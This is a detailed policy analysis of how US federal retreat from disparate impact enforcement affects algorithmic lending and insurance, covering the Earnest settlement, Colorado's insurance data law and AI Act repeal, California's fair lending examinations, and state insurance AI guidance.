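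One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often a college's borrowers default on their loans. Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and payment record, but one attended a college with a 4% default rate and the other a college with a 12% rate. The second applicant would get a lower score because more borrowers from that college had defaulted. Campbell alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest stopped using it in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

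Other allegations concerned human judgement and fixed rules. Until 2018 underwriters could override the model's recommendations, and Earnest had no written policy for doing so. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Until June 2023 Earnest automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card before considering whether they could repay. Staff who turned down applicants had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes omitted educational variables, so some applicants received the wrong explanation.

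Campbell brought her allegations under Chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices. Some rested on violations of ECOA, and the CFPB's later rule would weaken those that relied on disparate impact. She also alleged that Earnest had acted unfairly or deceptively by deploying its models without reasonable safeguards, including tests for disparate impact. She argued that customers who saw Earnest advertise its technology could reasonably expect the company to have made sure it was lawful. The CFPB cannot repeal a state consumer law, but the argument about safeguards would be harder to make if no law prohibited the disparity a test would reveal.

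*No AI Law No Problem*, an analysis by the law firm Hudson Cook, concludes that the state objected to the lack of testing, not to the use of public default data. That reading is too reassuring for lenders, because Campbell also alleged that Earnest violated ECOA each time it used that data. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. It must also keep underwriting records for four years, almost twice as long as Regulation B generally requires. It may no longer use the default rate or a college's rank in its models. The attorney general can demand raw data on Massachusetts customers.

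Earnest had 180 days to review its compliance, 90 more to correct any problems and another 60 to report to the state. It must then submit three annual reports. If it uses all the time allowed, its reporting will continue until about mid-2029, after the next president takes office.

However, the settlement sets no maximum gap between groups and does not specify how to calculate the gap. It requires tests that ensure compliance with fair lending law, so Earnest could argue that the CFPB's rule has reduced what the tests must look for under ECOA. The state could reply that its own law still requires a test for disparate impact. The settlement also gives a change in regulatory guidance as an example of an event that may require extra testing, so the federal retreat could oblige Earnest to test again.

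Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Disparate Impact Lives*, told lenders within days that disparate impact was still a viable legal theory. The settlement is better evidence than such advice because it imposes specific duties on a company, Earnest. But Earnest agreed to those duties, and other lenders don't have to adopt them.

### State guidance and California's new examinations

On September 17, 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance that applies more widely but creates no new obligations. The attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts, New York, California, Illinois and Washington, told companies that they are responsible for ensuring their policies are fair and that collecting data can help. Lenders in those states have a clearer warning that an attorney general may sue, but the guidance sets no testing schedule and does not define an acceptable result.

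California has gone further by requiring examinations. McNamara (2026) reported on October 6, in *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust*, that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the California Fair Lending Examination Act the week before. Under the June version of the bill, the state's financial regulator would have to examine the banks, credit unions and mortgage companies it oversees at least once every four years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026). That group excludes national banks.

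An earlier version of Assemblymember Mia Bonta's bill included a statewide study of disparities, ratings for lenders' community investments, and a ban on state contracts for institutions with certain ratings, according to CalMatters. By June the bill had become mainly an examination requirement, and Bonta had agreed to limit it to mortgage lending. Mortgage companies already faced a general state examination at least every 48 months, so for them the bill added fair lending to an existing cycle.

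The June draft also had a legal flaw because it required the regulator to correct disparate impacts under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers only intentional discrimination. A lender could have objected, much as critics of Regulation B did, that the effects test had no basis in the statute. Bonta agreed to replace that reference with the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act and to require the correction of discriminatory effects that no legitimate business interest explains. This gives the examinations a basis in state law that a new reading of ECOA cannot remove.

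The California Bankers Association objected that lenders would face duplicate examinations and that the cost would fall hardest on small banks. The complaint about duplication has some merit for intentional discrimination, which federal examiners still look for, but less for disparate impact, which the CFPB and the OCC have stopped examining. The bill's June draft let the state accept another regulator's examination in place of its own. Accepting a federal examination that did not cover disparate impact would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

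The Greenlining Institute's *California Legislature Passes AB 801, Calling on Governor Newsom to Protect Borrowers* argues that the examinations matter most for nonbank mortgage companies, which are now among California's largest mortgage lenders. Greenlining sponsored the bill, but its argument is sound, because a duty to examine every lender applies even when no rejected borrower suspects a pattern. But the public will learn little about individual lenders, because the June draft allowed the findings to be shared only with the lender, law enforcement and other regulators.

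### Mortgage and small-business data

Outside researchers depend mainly on public records. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) notes that lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets, so outcome statistics may be the only way to detect a problem.

HMDA, the main source of mortgage data, remained unchanged as of May 2026, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Greenlining, for example, uses the data to compare racial groups' access to loans in California. The public records also include loan costs and broad ranges for borrowers' debt relative to income. They omit credit scores, which regulators can see, so outsiders already lack one of the most important controls.

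If a government cut the fields for debt and property value, researchers could still calculate the gap in denials but could explain less of it. Lenders could then argue, as they did in 1990, that the records leave out the facts behind their decisions. If the government kept the field for interest rates but dropped the one for upfront charges, researchers could wrongly conclude that a borrower who accepted a higher rate to pay fewer points had been given a worse price. Removing applicants' race would do the most damage, because researchers would have to estimate it from neighbourhoods, without the surnames that BISG also uses.

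Small-business lending has no comparable national record. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required the CFPB to collect the data for one, but the bureau's 2023 rule faced lawsuits and delays. A narrower version took effect on June 30, 2026, and lenders don't have to start collecting data under it until January 1, 2028.

The new rule raises the threshold for coverage from 100 to 1,000 eligible small-business loans in each of two consecutive years. A lender that made 1,500 in 2026 and 900 in 2027 would not have to start complying in 2028. The CFPB also lowered the revenue limit for a small business from $5 million to $1 million a year and excluded farm loans and merchant cash advances, in which a business sells part of its future revenue for money now. It said starting with core products and lenders would improve the quality of the data and limit the burden.

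The bureau also removed several fields that the 2023 rule would have required:

| Field removed | What researchers could have studied with it |
|---|---|
| Pricing | Whether owners of different races paid different rates |
| Reasons for denial | Whether lenders rejected different groups for different reasons |
| Application method | Whether gaps were larger online or in person |
| Application recipient | Whether gaps were larger when businesses applied through a third party |
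| Number of workers | Whether businesses with similar workforces received similar treatment |

The lost pricing data may matter most. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applications from both Black-owned and white-owned businesses, but charges Black-owned businesses 12% interest and white-owned businesses 9%. The remaining data would show the equal approval rates but not the price gap. The case against Ally was entirely about price, so records like these would not have revealed the disparity.

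No lender had yet had to report, so researchers have lost the early years of data that the 2023 rule would have produced rather than an existing series. A later CFPB could restore the fields for future loans, but it would struggle to reconstruct past prices and denial reasons that lenders had not kept. KPMG adds that the new rule does not address the 2023 rule's plans for eventually publishing the data, so it is unclear how much outsiders will see.

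### Examiners and fair housing groups

Even complete records are of little use without people who can analyse them. Bonta told California's legislature that HUD's fair housing enforcement staff "has been cut by 65 percent". Greenlining repeats the figure, but neither gives staff numbers from before or after the cut, so the figure is best read as an advocate's estimate of a large reduction. According to the Senate committee's analysis, federal agencies also slowed or stopped their fair lending examinations in 2025. Furlan Nunes (2026), in *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB*, also mentions staffing limits at the CFPB but gives no figures.

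Some of the expertise has moved to private practice. Elena Babinecz, who once managed the CFPB's work on ECOA rules, now advises lenders at Baker Donelson. Companies can still pay for her knowledge, but a lawyer for lenders does not choose which companies to examine or order them to change a model. California will need people with similar skills for its new examinations, and the June draft would have let the state charge lenders the reasonable cost.

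Private non-profits also do part of this work, often with federal grants. They take complaints, help people bring cases, and send testers who pose as renters or borrowers. Glover (2026) says in *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* that HUD planned changes to the grant programme that would have defunded more than 100 of these groups. Glover wrote for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which represents such groups.

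On August 26, 2026, a federal judge blocked the plan because HUD had failed to justify such a sharp change (Williams, 2026, *Judge blocks HUD overhaul of fair housing grants*). The ruling spared the groups an immediate loss of funding, which might have forced some to dismiss investigators who would be hard to replace. But HUD could try again with better reasons, so a group that depends on the grants still cannot be sure of paying its investigators for the length of a lawsuit.

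## What does state insurance regulation show?

The states regulate insurance, so insurers had no federal examiners to lose in 2025. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal law cannot "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law that regulates insurance, so Congress has to be explicit when it wants to intervene. Home and car insurers use some of the same data as lenders, including credit scores, but state regulators apply their own standard of discrimination, which long predates the effects test and concerns risk instead of race.

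### Actuarial fairness

Every state lets insurers set prices by risk and many require it, according to Pallmeyer (2024), in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Todman*, a federal court ruling on home insurance. In insurance law, "unfair discrimination" means charging different prices to people with the same risk when no difference in cost justifies it. (The FTC's abandoned theory shared only the name.)

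Suppose a home insurer has equal numbers of white and Black customers and adds 25% to expected claims to cover its expenses and profit. Customers with high credit scores claim $800 a year on average and pay $1,000. Customers with low scores claim $1,200 and pay $1,500. If 70% of the white customers and 40% of the Black customers have high scores, the average premiums are:

- White customers: (0.7 × $1,000) + (0.3 × $1,500) = $1,150
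- Black customers: (0.4 × $1,000) + (0.6 × $1,500) = $1,300

Under the actuarial standard, a regulator has no reason to object, because everyone pays the same multiple of expected claims. Under the effects test, the $150 gap would lead the regulator to investigate whether the insurer could price risk another way. Suppose inspecting roofs and wiring would sort customers into the same two price levels just as accurately, and 60% of white customers and 50% of Black customers have homes in good condition. The gap would then fall to $50.

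| How the insurer sets prices | Average premium, white and Black customers | Actuarial standard | Effects test |
|---|---|---|---|
| By credit score | $1,150 and $1,300 | Passes | May fail, because inspections work as well with a smaller gap |
| By inspection | $1,200 and $1,250 | Passes | Probably passes |
| One price for everyone | $1,225 and $1,225 | May fail, because low-risk customers pay for high-risk ones | Passes |
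| By inspection, plus $100 for the half of each group that rarely compares prices | $1,250 and $1,300 | Fails, because people with the same risk pay different prices | The surcharge adds nothing to the gap |

A regulator can check whether an insurer meets the actuarial standard without knowing anyone's race. This makes the standard easier to enforce after a political reversal, but it also lets an insurer pass without learning whether its prices differ by race.

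### Race-based premiums

The actuarial standard did not stop insurers from pricing by race directly. For much of the twentieth century, life insurers sold small policies to cover burial costs. Many charged Black customers more, or paid them lower benefits, on the ground that Black Americans died younger on average. Those prices could count as fair if judged only by group averages.

Most insurers had stopped selling such policies by the 1970s, but some kept collecting the higher premiums on old ones. In June 2000, American General agreed to a settlement worth about $206 million, and MetLife settled similar claims in 2002. Customers of another insurer, Liberty National, sued under the civil rights statutes of 1866, and a federal appeals court held in 2001 that McCarran-Ferguson did not block their claims.

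These customers alleged that the insurers had sold people worse policies because they were Black. That is disparate treatment, so they did not need the effects test. Such treatment would still be unlawful after the federal changes of 2025 and 2026. But the customers relied on a law that banned using race, and the actuarial standard alone would not have banned it.

### Does the Fair Housing Act reach home insurers?

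The Fair Housing Act does not mention home insurance. HUD has long argued that the act still covers it, because banks rarely lend on an uninsured house. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this reasoning in 1992: "no insurance, no loan; no loan, no house". But the court also wrote that "risk discrimination is not race discrimination", and it did not decide whether the act covers unintended disparities in insurance.

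Other appeals courts split. The Fourth Circuit ruled in 1984 that the act does not cover insurers. In 2003 the Fifth Circuit let a disparate impact claim against Allstate proceed, because the state laws involved did not specifically address the practice the customers were challenging. The Eighth Circuit blocked a claim in 2008 because it would have interfered with Missouri's regulatory system.

*Ojo v. Farmers Group* shows how much depends on state law. A Black homeowner in Texas challenged his insurer's use of credit scores. The Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that such claims are possible in general, then asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Texas law allowed the practice. It answered that insurers may use race-neutral credit scoring even if it has a racially disparate impact, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Trump Administration Likely to Shield Property Insurers From 'Disparate Impact' Liability*.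 McCarran-Ferguson therefore blocked the claim. In a state whose law didn't address credit scoring, the same claim might have gone ahead.

HUD's 2013 disparate impact rule applied to home insurers, and three trade associations challenged it that year in two lawsuits. In 2014, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled for two of them, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) and an association that later dropped out, holding that the Fair Housing Act did not cover disparate impact. After *Inclusive Communities*, the same judge upheld the rule in September 2023. NAMIC responded that HUD was turning insurance "from a risk transfer system into an agent of political policymaking".

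The Property Casualty Insurers Association of America sued separately in Illinois and partly won, also in 2014. HUD had explained in half a page of its rule why insurers should get no exemption, and the judge sent the question back to HUD for a better explanation. HUD added eight pages in 2016 and another 17 when it restored the rule in 2023. In March 2024, Judge Pallmeyer found the explanation sufficient and ruled for HUD.

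Defending the rule in a brief for the NAMIC appeal, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) argued that underwriting and pricing are not "purely objective risk-sorting". The argument is strongest for activities that don't involve pricing risk, such as marketing and claims handling. In *Huskey v. State Farm* (2023), a judge let Black homeowners sue over allegations that the company's automated screening subjected their insurance claims to more scrutiny and delay. An actuarial table can justify a higher premium for an old roof, but it is hard to see how it would justify paying a claim more slowly. Eighteen Democratic attorneys general also supported HUD and denied that state law shields insurers from every disparate impact claim, according to State AG Report.

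The industry appealed in both cases. The Seventh Circuit was considering the Illinois case in January 2025, according to Law360's *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Adrianne Todman, et al* (2024). It does not appear to have decided the case. In the NAMIC appeal, HUD told the court it intended to reconsider the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) lists the deletions HUD proposed in January 2026. They do not include a 1989 regulation that applies the Fair Housing Act to insurers, so an insurer that deliberately refused Black homeowners would still violate HUD's rules.

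Repealing the disparate impact rule may change little in practice, because the rule seems to have exposed home insurers to the risk of lawsuits more than it led them to do testing. In the Illinois case, HUD argued that the industry could not show that the rule had led to more lawsuits or higher data costs. Pallmeyer called it "disappointing" that the association still relied on its members' predictions from about ten years earlier. If insurers had built large testing programmes because of the rule, their lawyers would have had good reason to describe them.

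### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

Colorado tried to create such a practice through state law. Senate Bill 21-169 passed the House 41 to 23 and the Senate 19 to 13 in its final vote there, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2021, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The law covers most personal insurance and is separate from the state's later general AI Act.

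The law is mainly about outside data, meaning information that an insurer uses to supplement its traditional methods. The statute lists credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation and court records, among other things. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), unfair discrimination includes using outside data, or a model built on it, when three conditions hold:

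1. The data or model correlates with race or another protected characteristic.
2. Its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
3. The outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs".

This combines the two older standards. The first two conditions come close to disparate impact, and the last is an actuarial defence. The home insurer that prices by credit score would probably comply, because differences in claims explain its whole $150 gap. But if customers with low scores claimed only $1,000 a year instead of $1,200, their premium should be $1,250, and costs would justify only $75 of the gap. The other $75 would count against the insurer.

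An ordinary rate review could also find that overcharge by comparing premiums with claims. Colorado adds a duty to check for it by race. However, the definition leaves out the last step of the effects test, so an insurer whose credit scores predict claims accurately could keep them even if home inspections would work equally well with a smaller racial gap. This protects customers less but avoids some of the objections in the federal opinions, because the insurer only has to remove a difference that costs do not explain, and that correction would be justified for customers of any race.

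The legislature also addressed the problem that discourages lenders from testing. Plaintiffs cannot obtain the documents an insurer gives the state's Division of Insurance or use them in a private lawsuit, although the commissioner can use them in enforcement. Plaintiffs might still argue that they can demand the insurer's own copies. The rules must also give insurers a reasonable time to fix a problem.

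This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the law. For a few years, the department that oversees the Division had to report annually to the legislature on the rules it had adopted and their effect on insurance prices. That duty expired on July 1, 2025, as the statute provided.

### Regulation 10-1-1

The Colorado Division of Insurance began with life insurance and held its first public meeting on February 17, 2022, as it announced in *You're Invited*. It published drafts of a governance rule in February and May 2023, according to JD Supra, and the rule, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect that November.

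The regulation covers management more than statistics. A life insurer that uses outside data must have its board or a board committee oversee the work. The insurer must keep an inventory of every data source and model, with version numbers and reasons for significant changes. It must also monitor whether models become less accurate, explain how it chooses vendors, and give customers enough information to respond to an adverse decision. Each year an officer signs a report of at most ten pages confirming compliance, or the company submits a plan to correct its failures. The statute protects many groups, but the regulation's duty to look for and correct unfair discrimination covers only race.

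On August 20, 2025, four months after Executive Order 14281, the Division extended these duties to private car insurers and health plans. The change took effect on October 15, and the newly covered companies had to file a progress report that December and their first full report on July 1, 2026, according to InsureReinsure. When a health plan relies on outside data in deciding to deny or change a request for care, it must also make a medical provider responsible for the decision.

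The same amendment narrowed the duty to correct. In 2023 life insurers had to remedy unfair discrimination "if detected". The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* requires a remedy "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", but the Division had established none. An insurer that detected a problem through its own testing could now argue that the regulation did not require it to act, although the statute's general ban on unfair discrimination would still apply.

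### The test Colorado proposed

The Division had published a draft of the missing test in September 2023. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a life insurer would have followed these steps every year:

1. Estimate each applicant's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names.
2. Compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for white applicants, using a logit regression that can control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
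3. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) or is smaller than five percentage points.
4. Do the same for the price per $1,000 of cover, and stop if the difference is not significant or the group pays less than 5% above the average for all policies.
5. If either gap is large enough to continue, test each outside variable to find the cause.

The threshold for approvals is much stricter than the four-fifths rule. If an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of similar Black applicants, the adverse impact ratio is 0.93, well above 0.80, but the six-point gap would lead to further testing. But the threshold is lenient when denials are rare. An insurer that denies 4% of white applicants and 8% of Black applicants could stop testing, even though it denies Black applicants twice as often.

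Small insurers could also pass because they have too few applicants. Leaving the controls aside, suppose an insurer approves 900 of 1,000 white applicants and 42 of 50 Black applicants. The rates are still 90% and 84%, but the p-value is about 0.18, so the insurer could stop. An insurer with ten times as many applicants and the same rates would have to continue.

The last step had a more serious flaw. The insurer would fit a regression predicting its own decisions from all the variables it used, then fit it again with estimated race added. If the weight on any outside variable changed at all, the draft deemed that variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer had to start fixing the problem immediately.

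Suppose a life insurer charges everyone $10 per $1,000 of cover and adds $2 for anyone who shops at a particular chain, although shopping there has no effect on how long people live. Half of its customers are Black. 80% of its Black customers shop at the chain, compared with 20% of its white customers. Black customers pay $11.60 on average, 5.5% above the overall average of $11, so the insurer has to test its variables. In the first regression, shopping at the chain has a weight of $2. Adding race doesn't change that weight, because the insurer's formula already explains every premium exactly. The variable passes, even though it causes the whole gap and is unrelated to risk.

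Real pricing formulas are more complicated, so a simple regression copies them imperfectly, and adding race will usually shift some weights slightly. The draft treated any shift as proof. A variable could therefore fail even if it predicted deaths well and the price difference matched the difference in cost, which the statute appears to allow. A better test would use deaths or claims as the outcome instead of the insurer's own decisions. A variable that merely stands in for race should then lose most of its predictive weight once race is in the model.

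### Where the testing rule stands

Life insurers disliked Colorado's approach from the start. Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers called it "extremely prescriptive" and said the detail in a draft rule was "unworkable", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. In 2024 his organisation wrote an alternative testing rule that would have let insurers choose how to estimate race.

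The American Academy of Actuaries (2024), a professional body, welcomed that flexibility but doubted whether Colorado had enough life insurance applications for reliable results. It also wanted the rule to cover only variables that contributed "materially" to a problem, which would have avoided the Division's mistake of counting any change. In a second letter that September, the Academy (2024) agreed with other participants that life insurance premiums are usually a poor outcome to test because they depend on many factors outside the model.

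These are mostly objections to errors in measurement, and better methods could answer many of them. The Division could combine several years of applications, for example, or set a minimum size for the change in a variable's weight. It did not publish a final rule, and instead kept excusing insurers from reporting on tests that it had not defined:

| Date of bulletin | What the Division told insurers |
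|---|---|
| October 18, 2024 | Life insurers need not describe testing in their reports for December 2024 |
| October 22, 2025 | The waiver also covers December 2025, but later reports should describe testing |
| June 10, 2026 | Life, car and health insurers need not describe testing until the Division adopts a testing rule |

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) had set an expectation for December 2026, but the June version removed it, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. As of early December 2026, the Division does not appear to have adopted a testing rule for any type of insurance, more than five years after the governor signed the law.

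### The model bulletin and New York's letter

Most other states that have acted on insurers' use of AI have followed the model bulletin adopted in December 2023 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The bulletin directs insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI and encourages them to test for errors, bias and unfair discrimination. It does not prescribe any racial measurement because it relies on existing state insurance law.

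New York asks more of insurers. In a circular letter of July 2024, its Department of Financial Services told them not to use outside data or AI in underwriting or pricing unless they could establish that the result was not unfairly or unlawfully discriminatory. An insurer should look for disproportionate effects on protected groups, then for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative. These steps are similar to the three in employment law. The letter suggests several statistics, including the adverse impact ratio, but leaves the choice to the insurer.

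| | Colorado | Model bulletin | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to measure | Racial gaps beyond what costs explain; method undecided | Errors, bias and unfair discrimination, by methods the insurer chooses | Disproportionate effects on protected groups, by methods the insurer chooses |
| Fixed threshold | Only in the 2023 draft | None | None |
| Search for a less discriminatory alternative | Not in the statute | Not required | Expected |
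| Legal form | Statute and binding regulation | Guidance | Guidance |

New York's letter comes closest to the testing that federal bank examiners abandoned, but because it is guidance, a later superintendent could withdraw it as quickly as the OCC changed its handbook. Colorado's statute would be harder to undo but does not yet require a particular test. The model bulletin is the most widely adopted and the vaguest of the three.

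States are still adding to these requirements. The NAIC has piloted a common tool for examining insurers' AI systems in 12 states, and in September 2026 it extended the pilot to machine learning (Law360, *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*). In November, California asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Connecticut has proposed ongoing tests of AI in underwriting and claims, along with ways to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

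### Why these rules have lasted

The federal reversal did not undo Colorado's law because states regulate insurance. The president's order applied to federal agencies, and the Division expanded its regulation four months later. McCarran-Ferguson also makes it difficult for the attorney general to argue that federal law overrides a state's disparate impact law on insurance.

McCarran-Ferguson restricts how courts read acts of Congress, so it cannot protect a state law that violates the Constitution. If courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's broader view of equal protection, an insurer could use it to challenge a state that ordered insurers to estimate customers' race and change their models because of the results. Colorado could reply that its statute targets only differences that costs do not justify. It would have more trouble defending the 2023 draft, which could have ruled out a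 variable that predicted deaths accurately. State control also protects states that want less testing, as in the Texas decision on credit scores.

The actuarial standard has lasted for a different reason. Insurers and their critics both accept that prices should reflect risk, so a change of government gives neither side much reason to abolish it. A state could probably keep checking whether a model overcharges some customers under almost any view of disparate impact. But the standard has survived partly because it requires less. It was compatible with race-based premiums, and it gives an insurer no reason to replace an accurate credit score with an equally accurate inspection.

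Slow rulemaking may also have protected Colorado's law. No insurer has had to change a model after failing the state's test, so companies have had less reason to sue. The delay seems to have begun before the federal reversal, because the Division had already missed the April 1, 2024 date that its draft set for the first results. Federal politics may have prolonged the delay since, but the technical objections alone could explain much of it.

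Colorado is weak evidence that a testing regime can survive a reversal, because its statute, inventories and annual reports have survived but the racial test they were meant to support has not started. New York may offer better evidence, because its insurers have had instructions since 2024 to look for disproportionate effects, but outsiders cannot easily see how many do so or what they find.

Colorado's delay could be less harmful than the loss of small-business lending data. The 2023 draft would have required life insurers to test every application since they first used outside data. The method needs only names, addresses and the insurer's own records, so if companies keep those records, including the ones for rejected applicants, a later commissioner could still measure the gaps for the years when nobody tested.

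## Why did some state and city AI audit laws fall and others stand?

Three years after passing its insurance law, Colorado tried to apply a similar idea to most of its economy. Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, covered AI systems that made or heavily influenced decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other important services. The legislature repealed it in 2026, before it took effect, but left the insurance law in place. New Jersey adopted a broad disparate impact rule, and New York City kept a law that makes employers publish racial gaps in their hiring software's results. All of these laws concern gaps between groups, so the choice of metric cannot by itself explain why only one was repealed.

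### Colorado's 2024 act

The act required "developers", which make AI systems, and "deployers", which use them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a law firm's comparison of the old and new laws, companies' other main duties were to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year, run a risk-management programme, give consumers detailed notices, and tell the attorney general about known or foreseeable discrimination.

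The act defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact". BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a software industry group's marked-up copy of the act, contains this wording. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing discrimination law. If an employer's software rejected more women than men, the gap would count as algorithmic discrimination only if another law already prohibited it. The act's main addition was therefore the duty to look for unlawful gaps and document the search.

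Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, but told legislators he had reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" it, according to Forman, Glasser and Shah, in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the 2025 session. Technology companies complained about the cost and the effect on innovation, and Polis called a special session that August. Legislators used the session to postpone the act from February to June 2026, StateScoop reported. In October, Polis set up a working group to find a compromise.

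### The executive order and xAI's lawsuit

On December 11, 2025, while the group was meeting, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order said Colorado's act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. It left out the word "unlawful", which came before "differential treatment or impact" in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination. The definition would not have covered an accurate model that produced a gap between groups if the company could justify that gap under existing law. The order's concern is more persuasive as a prediction that cautious companies might alter accurate models because they could not be sure a court would accept their justification.

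Taft's *Executive Order 14365* explains that the order did not overturn any state law. The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, making six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", and that Colorado's AI law would force it to change its training data and its models' standing instructions to suit the state's views. The speech argument does not depend on race, so if courts accepted it, developers could use it against other laws that require them to change what their models produce.

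The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. That exemption made the act easier to challenge than ordinary disparate impact law, because its text favoured some uses of race over others. But the legislature could have deleted the exemption and kept the impact assessments.

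On the day the department intervened, it joined xAI and Weiser in asking the court to pause the case while Colorado reconsidered the act. A magistrate judge agreed three days later. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), Colorado would not enforce the act until the court ruled on a request to block it, which xAI had not yet filed. The state also could not penalise violations that occurred up to 14 days after that ruling. Once Colorado adopted a new law or rules for the old one, xAI would have 28 days to file its request to block the act or an amended complaint, according to HR Dive (2026).

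Colorado replaced the act before any court had ruled on it. The new law dropped most of the provisions xAI had challenged, which could leave the court with little to decide, but the plaintiffs had indicated they might extend the suit to the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the litigation as continuing that month. The case seems to have stayed open without settling whether a state may require companies to prevent unintended discrimination by AI.

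### What Colorado cut and what it kept

Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it with changes 57 to 6, the Senate accepted those changes 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

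| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Risk-management programme | Required | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | None |
| Notice to consumers | Detailed notices before and after a decision | A general notice beforehand and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
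| Challenging a decision | Correction of data and an appeal | Correction of inaccurate data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention algorithmic discrimination, but it sets a fairly high standard for human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and must consider the underlying evidence rather than simply default to its answer.

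These rights help people find errors in their own cases but are poorly suited to finding a pattern. Suppose an employer's software rejects anyone who lives more than ten miles from the workplace, and as a result accepts 40% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.57. A rejected applicant can learn that the software used her address, but the address is correct, so she has nothing to fix. A human reviewer might make an exception for her, but neither of them will see the ratio, and the act does not require the employer to calculate it. A competent impact assessment under the 2024 act should have found the disparity.

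Companies must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they followed the act. The act's examples are version numbers, change logs, and documents about changes that reduce risk. These would help an investigator establish which version of the software rejected someone, but not how the software treated each racial group.

The employer could still face a discrimination claim. The act confirms that developers and deployers may be liable under existing state discrimination law, and that using software is no excuse. It divides responsibility between them according to fault, and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Colorado therefore removed the duty to search for racial gaps but kept whatever liability other state laws already imposed.

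Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* predicts that these liability rules may lead companies to test anyway, because they can no longer pass the risk to others by contract. This is plausible for a software vendor with hundreds of customers, since one flawed product could produce many claims. It is less so for a small employer, which might decide, as some lenders do, that having a record of a gap is more dangerous than not knowing about it. The act does not make test results confidential.

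The replacement is stricter in one respect, because it removes the exemptions that the 2024 act gave many banks and credit unions. From January, a bank that uses a model to deny a loan in Colorado must explain the model's role. It can do so in the notice federal law already requires, if that notice contains the necessary information.

### Federal pressure, cost and the governor's doubts

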